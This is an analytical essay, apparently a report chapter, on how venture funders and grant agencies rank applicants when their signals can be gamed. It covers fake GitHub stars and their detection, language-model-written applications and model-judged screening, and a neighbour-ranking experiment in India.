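Ranking by estimated effect is also subject to the optimizer's curse. In the Kenyan data, Haushofer and colleagues found that simpler statistical methods greatly overestimated the gains of the households those methods selected. They also note that conventional methods are known to be biased towards finding that the worst-off gain most. If bad luck lowers the recorded results of some unfunded firms, a model fitted to those results will underestimate how similar firms would do without funding, Y(0), and so overestimate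 their gain from it. Bryan and colleagues reduced this risk by never using a borrower's own results to predict that borrower's gain.

Still, even a poor estimate of the effect can rank applicants by τ better than a perfect forecast of Y(1) would. If Y(0) and the estimate's errors are both unrelated to τ, this happens whenever the errors vary less than Y(0) does. In the earlier example, Y(0) had three times the standard deviation of τ, so a perfect forecast of Y(1) had a correlation of 0.32 with τ. An estimate whose errors had twice the standard deviation of τ would have a correlation of 1/√5, or about 0.45.

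*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) used five datasets to test a similar choice, between ranking people by the estimated effect of help and ranking them by risk, meaning how badly they would do without it. Ranking by risk should usually beat choosing at random. But for a funder that counts all gains equally, ranking by effect did at least as well as ranking by risk on every dataset and typically better, even when the estimates were quite severely biased. The advantage shrank when the funder gave more weight to people at high risk.

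A funder can sometimes rank applicants by outcome rather than by the effect of the money. McKenzie and Sansone point out that investors and lenders mostly care about the outcome. The two rankings are also the same if the money raises every firm's results by the same percentage, or if every applicant would achieve about the same without it. A foundation that pays for experiments nobody else would fund is close to the last case, because without the grant there is no experiment and Y(0) is zero. Choosing applicants by a label such as follow-on funding moves the foundation away from that case, because it favours those who appeal to other investors, and they are the most likely to find the money elsewhere.

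A funder that can't estimate effects could ask its reviewers what each applicant would do without the money. The Egyptian loan officers' guesses about revenue give some reason to think the answers would be useful. Asking the applicants themselves seems less promising, because McKenzie found that business owners who had taken part in the Nigerian competition couldn't tell how much winning had mattered to them. A funder with many similar applicants could copy the competition's lottery and draw the last places at random from those just below its top choices. Where scores predict as little as the Nigerian judges' did, the funder would lose almost nothing by doing this, and after a few years it would have a group of unfunded applicants to compare with the funded ones.

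## GitHub stars as a sign of a promising software company

The Egyptian borrowers had little reason to distort their answers, but software founders seeking venture capital have good reason to make their projects look popular. They know that many investors look at a project's stars on GitHub, the main website where programmers publish open-source code (code that anyone may read and reuse). Founders can buy these stars online for a few cents each. This is a clear case of adversarial Goodhart, because the founder pays to raise the star count without improving the company.

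A GitHub user stars a repository, which holds a project's code, by clicking a button. GitHub describes a star as a bookmark and the total as a rough measure of interest. Starring a project is free and doesn't require downloading the software. But three in four of the 791 developers surveyed in *What's in a GitHub Star?* (Borges and Valente, 2018) consider a project's star total before using or contributing to it.

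### Why investors count stars

Investors have little besides GitHub stars to measure in young open-source companies. In *So How Many Stars Is Enough?*, Segall (2023), a partner at the venture firm Redpoint, collected figures on 80 companies that make tools for developers. Of the 69 that had raised a seed round, at least 49 had no revenue at the time. Orosz (2025) explains in *The Pulse #119* that investors used stars instead because they assumed a company could eventually make money from developers' interest.

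According to Segall, many venture firms write programs that scan GitHub for fast-growing projects, and these programs most often use stars as their measure. Firms also advise their startups to show a chart of their rising star count when raising money, and put such charts in their own investment memos. Among the 54 companies that had published their code by the seed round, the median project had 2,850 stars. At the Series A stage, the median was 4,980.

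All of these companies got funded, so the medians can't show whether stars help an investor choose. If the median project that investors rejected also had 2,850 stars, the number would be useless for choosing. Segall also took many of the counts from the date when a company announced its round, by which time it had probably gained more stars. Segall wrote the guide because founders kept asking how much traction they needed, and some will still read the medians as targets.

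Runa Capital, a venture firm that backs open-source companies, publishes a ranking of startups by star growth alone. It chose a single public measure so that outsiders could check the results, and it uses relative growth so that famous projects don't crowd out newcomers. Its original quarterly formula was

annualised growth = (stars now / stars a quarter ago)⁴ − 1.

A project that goes from 1,000 stars to 2,000 in a quarter has an annualised growth rate of 2⁴ − 1 = 15, or 1,500%. A project with 50,000 stars would have to add another 50,000 in a quarter to match it. Measuring relative growth gives newcomers a chance, but they also need the fewest fake stars to inflate their growth rate.

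Since 2024, Runa Capital's ranking has used the fastest growth in stars over any 90-day period ending in the quarter. In its *Top trending OSS startups in Q2 2025*, the tenth-placed company's star count had grown 8.1-fold. A project with 1,000 stars would need 7,100 more to match that. Saxena, in a post on the professional network Peerlist, puts the lowest price of a star at $0.06, so these would cost about $430. Runa's staff check by hand that each project belongs to a startup, but neither its published method nor its change log mentions a filter for fake stars.

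According to Runa Capital's *ROSS Index Annual report 2023* (2024), 38% of the early-stage startups Runa had featured went on to raise venture money. Star growth may have identified good companies, but the ranking may also have advertised them, or other investors may have been following star growth too. Comparing the featured startups with those that narrowly missed the list would help to separate these explanations, but Runa gives no such comparison.

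Star counts have also grown a great deal since Segall's guide. The two leaders in Runa Capital's *Top trending open-source startups in Q2 2026* had more than 200,000 stars each, so a fund that still judged startups against the 2023 medians would probably overrate some of them.

### Two tests for fake stars

The largest study of the trade in stars is *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, by He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024). They built StarScout, a program that looks for two patterns a seller of stars would find hard to avoid, and ran it on records of 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024.

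StarScout's low-activity test flags an account that has starred one repository and done at most one other thing, in the same repository on the same day. Sellers' throwaway accounts fit this pattern, but so do real people who sign up, star a friend's project and never return. To reduce such false positives, StarScout ignores these stars unless a repository has at least 50 suspect ones. It uses 50 because sellers often set that as their minimum order.

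The lockstep test looks for accounts that repeatedly star the same projects at about the same time, as they would if a seller were using them to fill orders. He and colleagues treat a group of at least 50 accounts (n) and 10 repositories (m) as suspicious if every repository received stars from at least half of the accounts (ρ = 0.5) within 30 days (Δt). Each repository therefore needs stars from at least 25 of the accounts, though the 30 days can differ from one repository to another. Unrelated users might easily star one project in the same month, but they are unlikely to overlap this much on ten projects.

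StarScout detected 6.0 million suspected fake stars in 26,254 repositories, 4.93 million of them through the lockstep test. Some of these repositories had not paid for stars, because fake accounts also star well-known projects, apparently as camouflage. Hao He and colleagues therefore kept only repositories where more than 10% of all stars were fake and where, in at least one month, there were more than 50 fake stars and fewer real ones than fake. This left 18,617 repositories with suspected campaigns, which had received 3.81 million fake stars from about 301,000 accounts.

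To see how many fakes StarScout misses, the researchers ran it on a known malware operation that had used fake stars. It caught 81% of the operation's 847 repositories and 76% of its accounts. They couldn't directly check how many repositories and accounts it had flagged wrongly, so they checked how many had since disappeared from GitHub. About 90% of the repositories flagged for fake-star campaigns had gone, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 4%.

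These checks are convincing for malware but much less so for startups. GitHub removes malware because it is malware, so a high deletion rate doesn't show that StarScout is right about a legitimate company that is still online. The low-activity test can also flag a legitimate company when a successful launch attracts newcomers who star its project and leave. Before the researchers filtered the results, only 14% of the repositories this test flagged had disappeared, compared with 82% for the lockstep test. He et al. say StarScout's evidence alone doesn't justify punishing anyone, and they avoid naming repositories that aren't obviously malicious.

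### What the stars were promoting

Fake-star campaigns began to grow in 2022 and surged in 2024. In July 2024, they involved 3,499 repositories, or one in six of those that gained at least 50 stars that month. A fund whose scanning program used that threshold would have found many repositories with fake stars.

Most of these repositories would not have fooled an analyst who opened the page. He et al. couldn't inspect the deleted ones, but many had names that promised pirated software, video game cheats or cryptocurrency trading bots. They infer that most were disguised malware, because similar repositories still online contained malware.

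They then classified about 580 of the 1,783 campaign repositories that were still online. Their selection included every surviving repository that had appeared on GitHub's trending page or in a package registry (a catalogue from which developers install software), and a random sample of the rest. Spam and phishing made up 23% of those classified and AI projects 17%, followed by blockchain projects, software tools and tutorials. Scaling up the random sample suggests that about 270 of the 1,783 were AI projects, some of which accompanied academic papers rather than products.

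Startups therefore account for only a small part of the six million fake stars. More startups could be buying fake stars than these figures suggest, because a seller with older, more active accounts would be harder to detect and would probably appeal to a company with a reputation to lose.

### Whether bought stars attract real ones

A founder might buy stars in the hope that a popular-looking project will attract real users. To test this, He and colleagues modelled how many real stars a repository gained each month, using the real and fake stars it had gained earlier. With all counts in logarithms, their main result was

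real(t) = 0.364 real(t−1) + 0.148 real(t−2) + 0.097 real(earlier) + 0.074 fake(t−1) + 0.029 fake(t−2) − 0.045 fake(earlier) + fixed effects.

The fixed effects account for lasting differences between repositories and GitHub-wide changes over time. A 1% rise in fake stars goes with 0.07% more real stars the next month, compared with 0.36% for a 1% rise in real stars. After two months, the association between fake stars and later real stars turns negative.

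He and colleagues warn that this doesn't establish cause and effect. Most of their records were too short for a standard test of whether one series helps to predict another, and something they didn't measure could explain the pattern. For example, they suggest that a short-sighted, inexperienced developer might both buy stars and build a project that few people like. The early gain could also come from the attention a product launch attracts, if founders buy stars in the same month. The researchers still advise founders that buying stars is ineffective. That may be right for a founder who wants users, but one who needs to impress an investor next month may not care what happens after two months.

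To separate cause from effect, Shen and Sood (2026) assigned stars at random in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*. They took 622 newly published Python software packages, asked people they knew to star 100 of them, and bought 50 more stars for each of 25 of those. By the end, the median package in the group with bought stars had 69 more stars than the control group's median. Over the next few months, Shen and Sood detected no effect on downloads or on other developers' contributions.

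The experiment was small, and 69 stars is far below 2,850. Shen and Sood say a larger or longer campaign might work. They also suggest that developers have good reason to look beyond the count, since a bad package can break their own software. An investor's scanning program checks only the count, so developers' scepticism does little to protect a fund that uses one.

### Whether bought stars attract money

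No study has shown that bought stars led to an investment. index.vn's *Six million fake GitHub stars fuel startup funding fraud, study finds* credits He and colleagues with showing this, but they didn't measure funding. They cite reports that startups buy stars because investors look at them, which is evidence of a motive but doesn't show that buying stars helped startups raise money.

The closest evidence concerns real activity on GitHub. Conti, Peukert and Roche (2025), in *Beefing IT Up for Your Investor?*, linked 160,065 American startups to their GitHub accounts and compared similar companies with and without activity there. Startups became substantially more likely to raise money after they began engaging with open-source communities. The relationship was weaker for companies that used GitHub only for internal work. Conti and colleagues think one important reason is that the communities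 gave startups outside knowledge, which helped them build a product.

An earlier version of the study, which Roche (2021) summarises, found that startups increased their GitHub activity in the year before their first funding round and reduced it in the year after. This pattern is consistent with founders trying to impress investors, but also with founders relying on free outside help until they could afford to hire people.

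Buying stars can be tempting even if it rarely works. At $0.06 each, 2,850 stars cost $171. If a founder counts all of a $1 million seed round as a gain, the purchase pays for itself when it raises the chance of getting that round by about one in 6,000. This ignores the shares the founder gives up and the damage if an investor finds out, but the purchase would still look worthwhile at a much higher cost.

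### The investors' reply

Segall compares stars to a good résumé, which can get a candidate an interview but not the job. The comparison is partly right, because investors who meet the founders, try the product and speak to its users will catch many weak companies that bought stars to get onto the list. But those investors are less likely to notice the companies that lost a place on the list as a result.

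Suppose a fund scans 1,000 projects and meets the founders of the 50 with the fastest star growth. If all the growth were real, five of those 50 would be worth backing. Now suppose 15 weak projects buy stars and take 15 of the 50 places. Even if the partners recognise all 15 as weak, they waste 15 meetings. If the projects that lost their places were as good as the rest of the 50, the fund also misses 1.5 of the five good companies on average. It makes no bad investment, so it has no reason to suspect its scanning program.

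Segall's guide also gives stars a larger role than the résumé comparison implies. It says that, as evidence of traction, stars are "often enough at the seed stage". By its rules of thumb, a startup with no customers or revenue can raise a seed round if it has a good team, a good market and one sign of community interest, which may be stars. But Segall also says that a very strong team can raise money before it has published anything, and that no investor would turn a company down for having 1,500 stars instead of 2,000. Bought stars are therefore most likely to matter for founders whose team is good but not famous and who have nothing else to show.

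### Rules and enforcement

GitHub's rules forbid buying stars, trading them or offering gifts for them, as He and colleagues note. Orosz reports that GitHub has teams that suspend accounts for such abuse. Orosz expects stricter enforcement to make bought stars more expensive without ending the trade. Higher prices would still help, because doubling the cost of tampering halves the amount in Hennessy and Goodhart's model.

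GitHub has made stars harder to check independently. In June, it announced that only a repository's administrators and collaborators would be able to see the list of who had starred it (GitHub, *Upcoming access restrictions to public API endpoints and UI views*, 2026). GitHub said spammers were using these lists to collect people's data. The change also broke the charts of star growth on the website Star History (Tianzhou, *GitHub Has Restricted Access to Star Data*, 2026). In September, GitHub restored the counts over time, without the names (GitHub, *New API endpoint provides privacy-safe star history data*, 2026).

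An investor can therefore see that a project gained 3,000 stars in a week but can't run either of StarScout's tests, which depend on knowing which accounts gave the stars. A burst alone is weak evidence of manipulation. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026) examined popular software for building AI agents and flagged stars with at least two warning signs, such as a new account, an empty profile or an hour of unusually heavy starring. It treats even these as anomalies rather than proof, because a project that goes viral can produce the same pattern. A fund seriously considering an applicant could ask the founder to add one of its analysts as a collaborator, who could then see which accounts starred the project.

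The legal risk to buyers is harder to judge. According to index.vn, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, has banned buying and selling fake indicators of online influence for commercial purposes since October 2024, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The same article says that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, has pursued startups for inflating their figures to attract investors, but has brought no case directly about stars. Nisli writes in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that SEC examinations mainly reach firms registered with the agency, and so miss most young startups that raise money privately.

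### Downloads and other signals

Downloads are also easy to fake, though they seem closer to real use than stars do. In a second experiment, Shen and Sood wrote a script that downloaded each of 4,814 Python packages 100 times. These appeared in the official records as downloads by people, and the median treated package finished 83 downloads ahead of the control group. As with the stars, the higher counts attracted no detectable extra downloads.

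Criminals already fake downloads on a larger scale. Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals abused GitHub, YouTube and VirusTotal to push crypto-stealing malware* (2026) describes malicious programs with more than 44,000 recorded downloads on SourceForge, another site that distributes software. About 37,460 of these appeared to come from Android devices, although the programs ran only on Windows and macOS. Researchers at the security company Check Point suspect the criminals used a bank of phones to raise the count. An investor who saw only the total would have missed the mismatch that exposed them.

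Signs of a busy project can be faked too. *Weaponizing the Commons* (2026) collected 392 cases of abuse on GitHub, and its categories include invented contributors and automatic, meaningless updates. Neely (2026), in *Manufactured credibility meets AI-assisted discovery (Island)*, reports that attackers faked the stars, copies and development histories of 88 repositories, and that ChatGPT recommended one of them when researchers asked it for the best options. The researchers couldn't tell which signal, if any, had caused the recommendation. A fund that asks a language model to find promising projects also risks being recommended one with faked signals.

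Some signals have held up better than stars. Hao He and colleagues found that accounts in fake-star campaigns rarely reported bugs, proposed changes to code or wrote comments. They also checked 738 published packages linked to campaign repositories and found that 70% had no other package in their registry depending on them. A fund could count the packages that depend on a startup's software instead of counting its stars. Sellers have had little reason to fake dependent packages so far, but if investors started to rank startups by that number, someone could write a script to publish packages that depend on a client's.

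Segall gives more weight to which companies use a product, and whether they rely on it for important work, than to the growth of its downloads. An investor can check this by phoning those companies. Founders could still cheat, but they would have to find someone at a real company willing to lie for them. Phoning customers of 1,000 projects would take too long, so a fund would still need a quicker measure to decide whose customers to phone.

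## Applications written with, and for, language models

At venture firms that rely heavily on AI, a startup often has to pass an automated filter before a person looks at it. Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital*, interviewed 30 people at such firms between May and December 2025. Most of the data-driven firms score startups, and a person reviews only those that reach a set score. One firm's system takes in about 1,000 leads a week and forwards a few dozen. Another firm estimates that only the top 5 to 7% of teams get direct attention from a partner. The researchers sought out firms that were among the most advanced in using AI, so the average investor probably automates less.

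Founders supply much of what these systems process, including pitch decks, application forms, websites and personal profiles. Interviewees said some founders adjust their websites and profiles to match the keywords and categories they think the systems favour. Some investors see this as resourceful and expect to separate substance from presentation in later meetings. Others have added verification steps so that a profile tailored to the systems doesn't give a startup an early advantage.

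The relaxed view has some merit, because a founder who works out what investors look for may also be good at working out what customers want. But, as with purchased GitHub stars, later meetings can't help a better startup that the filter has already rejected. For a related reason, some of the firms set their filters loosely, accepting more weak startups to avoid losing unusual founders. The interviews record only what investors have noticed, so they don't show how common this tuning is or how well it works.

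### Why effort made an application informative

A carefully tailored application used to be useful evidence partly because it took effort. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained that a signal can reveal quality if it is harder for weaker candidates to send than for stronger ones.

Suppose 100 founders, 20 of them strong, apply to a fund that has time for 20 meetings. A meeting is worth 100 units of effort to every founder. Writing an application tailored to the fund takes a strong founder 40 units but a weak one 150, because a weak founder first has to learn about the market. If the fund meets only people who send tailored applications, the strong founders will write them and the weak ones won't, so all 20 meetings will go to strong founders.

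Now suppose a language model cuts the cost to 1 for everyone. All 100 founders send tailored applications, and a fund that picks 20 founders at random meets four strong ones on average. The applications look better than before, but the founders are no stronger, and the fund can no longer use the applications to tell which founders are strong.

### Tailored proposals before and after ChatGPT

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this change on Freelancer.com, where employers hire freelancers for short jobs. Their data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Each applicant names a price and writes a short proposal.

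The researchers used a language model to grade proposals on nine criteria, such as whether the applicant had read the job details and understood the job's goal. They gave double weight to the five criteria about tailoring. If a proposal was nearly identical to another by the same person, they gave it no credit for tailoring. The total score ranges from 0 to 18. In the table, the later period starts in late March 2024, almost a year after the website introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals.

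| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 2.96 | 4.63 |
| Price cut that helps an applicant as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star result for each extra point, among people hired | +1.7 percentage points | none |

Before ChatGPT, employers strongly preferred applicants with tailored proposals, and they were right to, because those applicants were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Afterwards, a proposal's tailoring score no longer predicted the rating. Employers seem to have noticed, since the effect of each extra point of that score on their choices fell by about two-thirds.

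Proposals' scores varied more than they had before ChatGPT, but the differences were no longer much of a guide to the applicants. Galdin and Silbert found the reason in records of how long each person took between opening a job post and applying. Back then, the same freelancer wrote a more tailored proposal when he or she spent longer on it. Among proposals written with the website's AI tool, those that took longer scored lower. Time spent still predicted a five-star result almost as well as it had before, but employers couldn't see it and could no longer infer it from the proposal.

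These comparisons include ratings only for people employers hired, so they have a selective labels problem. Galdin and Silbert think this makes the earlier relationship look weaker than it was. Other things also changed between the two periods. The average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT's release and 63 after, so employers had more applications to read and considered a smaller share of them.

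To isolate the effect of losing the signal, the researchers built a model of the market from the earlier data. They estimated that the correlation between a proposal's score and the applicant's ability had been 0.55, slightly higher than the correlation between score and true value in the invented fund. They then simulated the same market without written proposals. In this simulation, employers hired people from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and people from the bottom fifth 14% more often, partly because abler freelancers tended to charge more, which put them at a disadvantage when employers had little information besides price. Reputation on the website was a poor substitute for proposals, because applicants' visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

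The simulation shows an extreme case, since real employers still gave some weight to tailored proposals in 2024. Employers in the simulation lost almost nothing overall, because a 5% fall in average wages made up for the weaker hires. A foundation that pays every winner the same grant would have no such saving. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) also used data from Freelancer.com in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. They found that employers turned to applicants' past work when cover letters became less informative, but found no evidence that overall hiring rates or wages changed. Past work is a sensible replacement, though it can't help an employer or a fund judge someone who is just starting out.

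### When help with writing improves the choice

Some able people write badly, especially in a second language, and a funder that judges them by their prose will underrate them. A writing tool could correct this mistake. Whether it improves the funder's choices depends on who gains most from the tool, as Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, show with a simple model. The quality of a pitch is

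s = a + e + b + ε,

where a is effort, e is the applicant's expertise, b is the boost from AI and ε is random noise. In the model every applicant chooses the same effort, so effort doesn't help to distinguish them. The share of the variation in expertise that a reader can recover from the pitch is then

(Var(e) + Cov(e, b))² / (Var(e) × Var(s)).

Suppose expertise and noise each have a variance of 1. Without AI, the share is 1/2. If AI gives everyone the same boost, the share remains 1/2, because the reader can expect better pitches. If the boost instead varies between applicants, also with a variance of 1, the share depends on how the boost correlates with expertise.

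| Correlation between AI boost and expertise | Share of variation in expertise that the pitch reveals |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 13% |
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 56% |

The tool makes pitches more informative only when experts gain much more from it than non-experts do. Gains unrelated to expertise add noise. In this example, the correlation between expertise and gains has to exceed about 0.37, and at 0.2 the share is still only 42%.

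Cowgill and colleagues ran an experiment in 2023 with 343 people who wrote startup pitches or job applications. Each person wrote about one field in which they had experience and one in which they had none, first alone and then with ChatGPT. The researchers then asked 801 people with experience of investing or hiring to estimate how likely each writer was to have worked in the field. ChatGPT made the pitches better but increased the readers' errors by 4 to 9%. It also raised readers' demand for more expensive evidence, such as a background check or market research, by about 6 to 9%.

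The result reversed for writers from countries where English is not a main language. Experts in this group gained more from ChatGPT than non-experts did, and readers became better at telling the two apart. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts can guide the tool with the English terms of their trade, which non-experts with weak English can't do. This supports the case for writing tools, but only where they help able applicants considerably more than others. That advantage could shrink as the tools improve and need less guidance.

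The writers were paid participants in an online study, and readers knew which pitches involved ChatGPT. Real investors usually have to guess, which probably makes judging harder. The experiment also measured whether readers could identify experience, which is only a proxy for how well a startup will do.

### When a model reads the application

A founder who uses a language model to write an application may gain even more if a language model also reads it. Laurito and colleagues, in *AI-AI Bias* (2024), asked models to choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, recalculated the results from the published counts. GPT-4's product descriptions won between 77% and 95% of the time, depending on which of five models was choosing. Human judges chose them 36%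 of the time.

The difference was smaller for texts closer to a funding application. For abstracts of scientific papers, the models chose the model-written version about 61% of the time on average. In a typical test with records of order effects, the model's choice depended only on the order of the two texts for about 40% of the items. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so this effect pulled the results towards 50% but did not favour either kind of author.

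Founders don't seem to need to use the same model as the investor. Żatuchin found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than the general pattern would predict, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data rule out a large effect but not a small one.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, report a stronger preference in a more practical setting. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common, and had several models write their own versions and then judge the résumés. The major models' bias towards their own versions over the human ones ranged from 67% to 82%, on a measure that allows for differences in quality. When the alternative came from a different model, DeepSeek-V3 clearly favoured its own versions, but GPT-4o had no consistent preference.

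In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who had used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who had written their own résumés. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. Because the comparison is with human-written résumés, much of the advantage may come from using any good model, and the result doesn't conflict with Żatuchin's finding.

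Strong selection can turn a modest bonus for style into a large advantage. In the invented fund, scores have a standard deviation of 2. Suppose half the applicants use a language model, which adds one point to their scores, and that their use of it is unrelated to quality. Model users would make up about 60% of the fund's picks if it kept the top half of applicants, and about 80% if it kept the top 1%. At the 1% cutoff, the average true value of the picks falls only from 1.33 to 1.30, so the fund would be very unlikely to notice the effect from its results. Most of the harm falls on good applicants who wrote their own applications.

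Xu and colleagues reduced the bias by 17 to 63% with two simple changes. They told the model to ignore where a résumé came from and judge only its content, or they had it vote alongside smaller models that were worse at recognising their own text. A fund could also have one model rewrite every application in the same style before scoring. Żatuchin cites evidence that this reduces models' preference for their own answers by a third to a half. None of these remedies removes the bias completely. Some applicants may try to manipulate an automated reviewer, which is another reason not to reject anyone on its score alone.

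### Research ideas before and after someone carries them out

Polish can mislead human experts too, even when they are judging the idea and not the prose. Si, Hashimoto and Yang found in an experiment that experts rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), they recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas of both kinds, to test whether the model's ideas led to better research. They randomly assigned 24 people an idea from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 people a human idea, within topics each person had chosen.

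Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. They could change experimental details but not the central method. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table gives average scores out of ten.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
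| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

A funder that read only the proposals would have preferred the AI ideas by about 0.8 points overall. After the projects were complete, the human ideas led by about 0.6 points. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, but the human ideas' final lead could be due to chance because there were only 43 projects.

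The reviewers' comments suggest a simpler explanation for the fall than the optimizer's curse, which does not obviously apply because the researchers did not pick the highest-scoring ideas. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work, and one wrote that the paper would be solid if the experiments succeeded. The finished papers showed whether the method had worked, and reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs.

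Some AI ideas also called for more work than anyone could do in three months. One included recruiting native speakers of several languages to judge a model's answers, which was a major reason reviewers found it exciting. The person who carried it out had to use automatic scoring instead. Five other AI ideas had a planned human evaluation replaced in this way, while no human idea did. Leaving out all six did not change the main result, so impractical plans account for only a small part of the gap.

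The ideas were all about ways of prompting language models, and much stronger models have appeared since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the study is poor evidence about how good AI ideas are now. It is better evidence about how well scores for proposals predict scores for the finished work. The two were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for AI ideas the correlation on excitement was moderately negative. A funder that picked the AI proposals rated most exciting might have done worse than one that picked at random.

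### What grant agencies are seeing

American research agencies have already funded many proposals written with language models. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined confidential proposals, including unsuccessful ones, that two large universities had submitted to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They also analysed the public summaries of all the grants the two agencies awarded. They estimated how much of each summary a language model had altered by comparing its vocabulary with that of summaries from 2021, both as originally written and after a model had rewritten them. The use of language models rose sharply from 2023.

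Qian and colleagues found that NIH proposals with high use of language models (75th percentile) were about four percentage points more likely to win funding than those with low use (25th percentile). They found no detectable difference at the NSF. They compared proposals by the same researcher, so the results don't simply reflect stronger scientists adopting the tools sooner. But a researcher may use the tools more on some kinds of project than on others, and Qian and colleagues don't claim that the tools caused the success.

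Proposals with more AI involvement were also closer in content to what the same agency had funded the year before. Among successful proposals, those with high AI use scored four or five percentile points lower in distinctiveness than those with low use. Wording doesn't seem to explain the difference, because having a model rewrite old summaries barely changed the measure. Agencies may end up with a more familiar portfolio, as with venture firms that adopted data-driven screening.

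The NIH grants with more AI involvement led to about 5% more papers in their first year or two, but to no detectable increase in the number of highly cited papers. If the agency judged its choices by the number of papers, it would conclude that they had improved, but the evidence so far shows no gain if its goal is important discoveries, though these may take longer to appear.

In Europe the more visible change is the number of applications. The European Research Council received 7,710 applications for its 2027 Starting Grants for early-career researchers, 60% more than a year earlier. According to ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*, the planned budget would pay for about 373 grants, compared with 421 in the previous round. The success rate would therefore fall from about one in 11 to one in 21.

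AI is one possible cause of the rise in applications. Another is that the council opened the scheme to people who had only just finished their doctorates and to people up to ten years past them. But The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* reports that applications for the council's Advanced Grants, which are for established researchers, rose by 37% between 2024 and 2026. The wider eligibility rules don't apply to those grants, so they can't explain that increase.

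Mari Moora of the University of Tartu, who has served on one of the council's panels, told ERR News that many recent applications seemed to be largely AI-written. Moora based this partly on their poor quality and lack of original ideas. This is weak evidence, because people also write dull applications themselves, and a good AI-assisted one would go unnoticed. Moora also thinks that a good, original idea has about the same chance of funding as before. That would be true if panels rejected all the extra weak applications. If they wrongly funded just 2% of the roughly 2,900 extra applications, those would take about 58 of the 373 grants.

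Funders are responding with rules and by asking for evidence that is harder to produce. According to Qian and colleagues, the NIH said in July 2025 that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original work. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, sets out its rules in *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*. Applicants may use AI to translate an application or improve its English without saying so, but they may not have it write whole sections without human involvement or use it during interviews.

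From October 2026 UKRI is also making more use of interviews and other in-person checks for higher-risk awards, according to Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI*. An interview tests whether applicants understand their own proposals, which a well-written document no longer proves. But it removes the writing help that let some able applicants compete in a second language, so interviewers would need to avoid mistaking fluency for understanding. Interviews also take too much time to replace the first round of screening, where most applicants are rejected.

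For that stage, UKRI will test having its own staff reject applications before expert review, and will explore using AI to help with assessment. It plans to start by comparing an AI system's conclusions on past applications with its own decisions. Close agreement would show that the system can reproduce the panels' judgements, including any bias towards polished proposals. To learn whether the system or the panels choose well, UKRI would also have to look at what the projects achieved, and it has those results mainly for the applicants it funded.

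## Field experiments with scores that applicants try to influence

Funders usually find out that people are gaming a score only after it has stopped working. Two research teams deliberately gave people a reason to game a score, so that they could measure the response and test a defence. In India the researchers paid people for honest answers, and in Kenya they changed the weights in the score.

### Neighbours ranking neighbours in India

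A lender that knows nothing about a tailor or a food-stall owner could ask the neighbours, who see how many customers come. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, tested this idea with 1,345 households on the outskirts of Amravati, a city in Maharashtra, India. Each household ran a business with no more than $1,000 of capital and no permanent paid staff. The researchers formed 274 groups of about five neighbours. Participants privately ranked everyone in their group, including themselves, on measures such as income and profits. They also ranked the treatment effect of a $100 grant, meaning how much it would add to the profits each person would have earned anyway. A lottery then gave the grant to a third of the participants.

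On average, the grant raised monthly profits by 9.4% of its value. For people whom neighbours had ranked in the top third, the estimated increase was 24% to 30%, or $24 to $30 a month from a $100 grant. If these figures are right, the other two-thirds gained almost nothing on average (between −1% and 2%).

The neighbours also knew things that an application form would miss. According to J-PAL's summary, *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs*, the top third by characteristics such as age, education and household size had a return of 13.6% a month. When the neighbours' rankings were added to those characteristics, the top third had a return of 38% a month. Highly ranked people spent more of the grant on stock and equipment than others did, and worked about ten more hours a week.

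The researchers then gave half the groups a reason to lie by telling them that the person with the highest average ranking would get extra lottery tickets. Accuracy fell by 30 to 34% in those groups because people favoured their friends and relatives. Two-thirds of the participants had a relative or close friend in their group. This is a serious loss, but the rankings were still informative. If the advantage of the top-ranked third shrinks in proportion to accuracy, as it does in the invented fund's model when the correlation falls, its members would still gain about twice the average.

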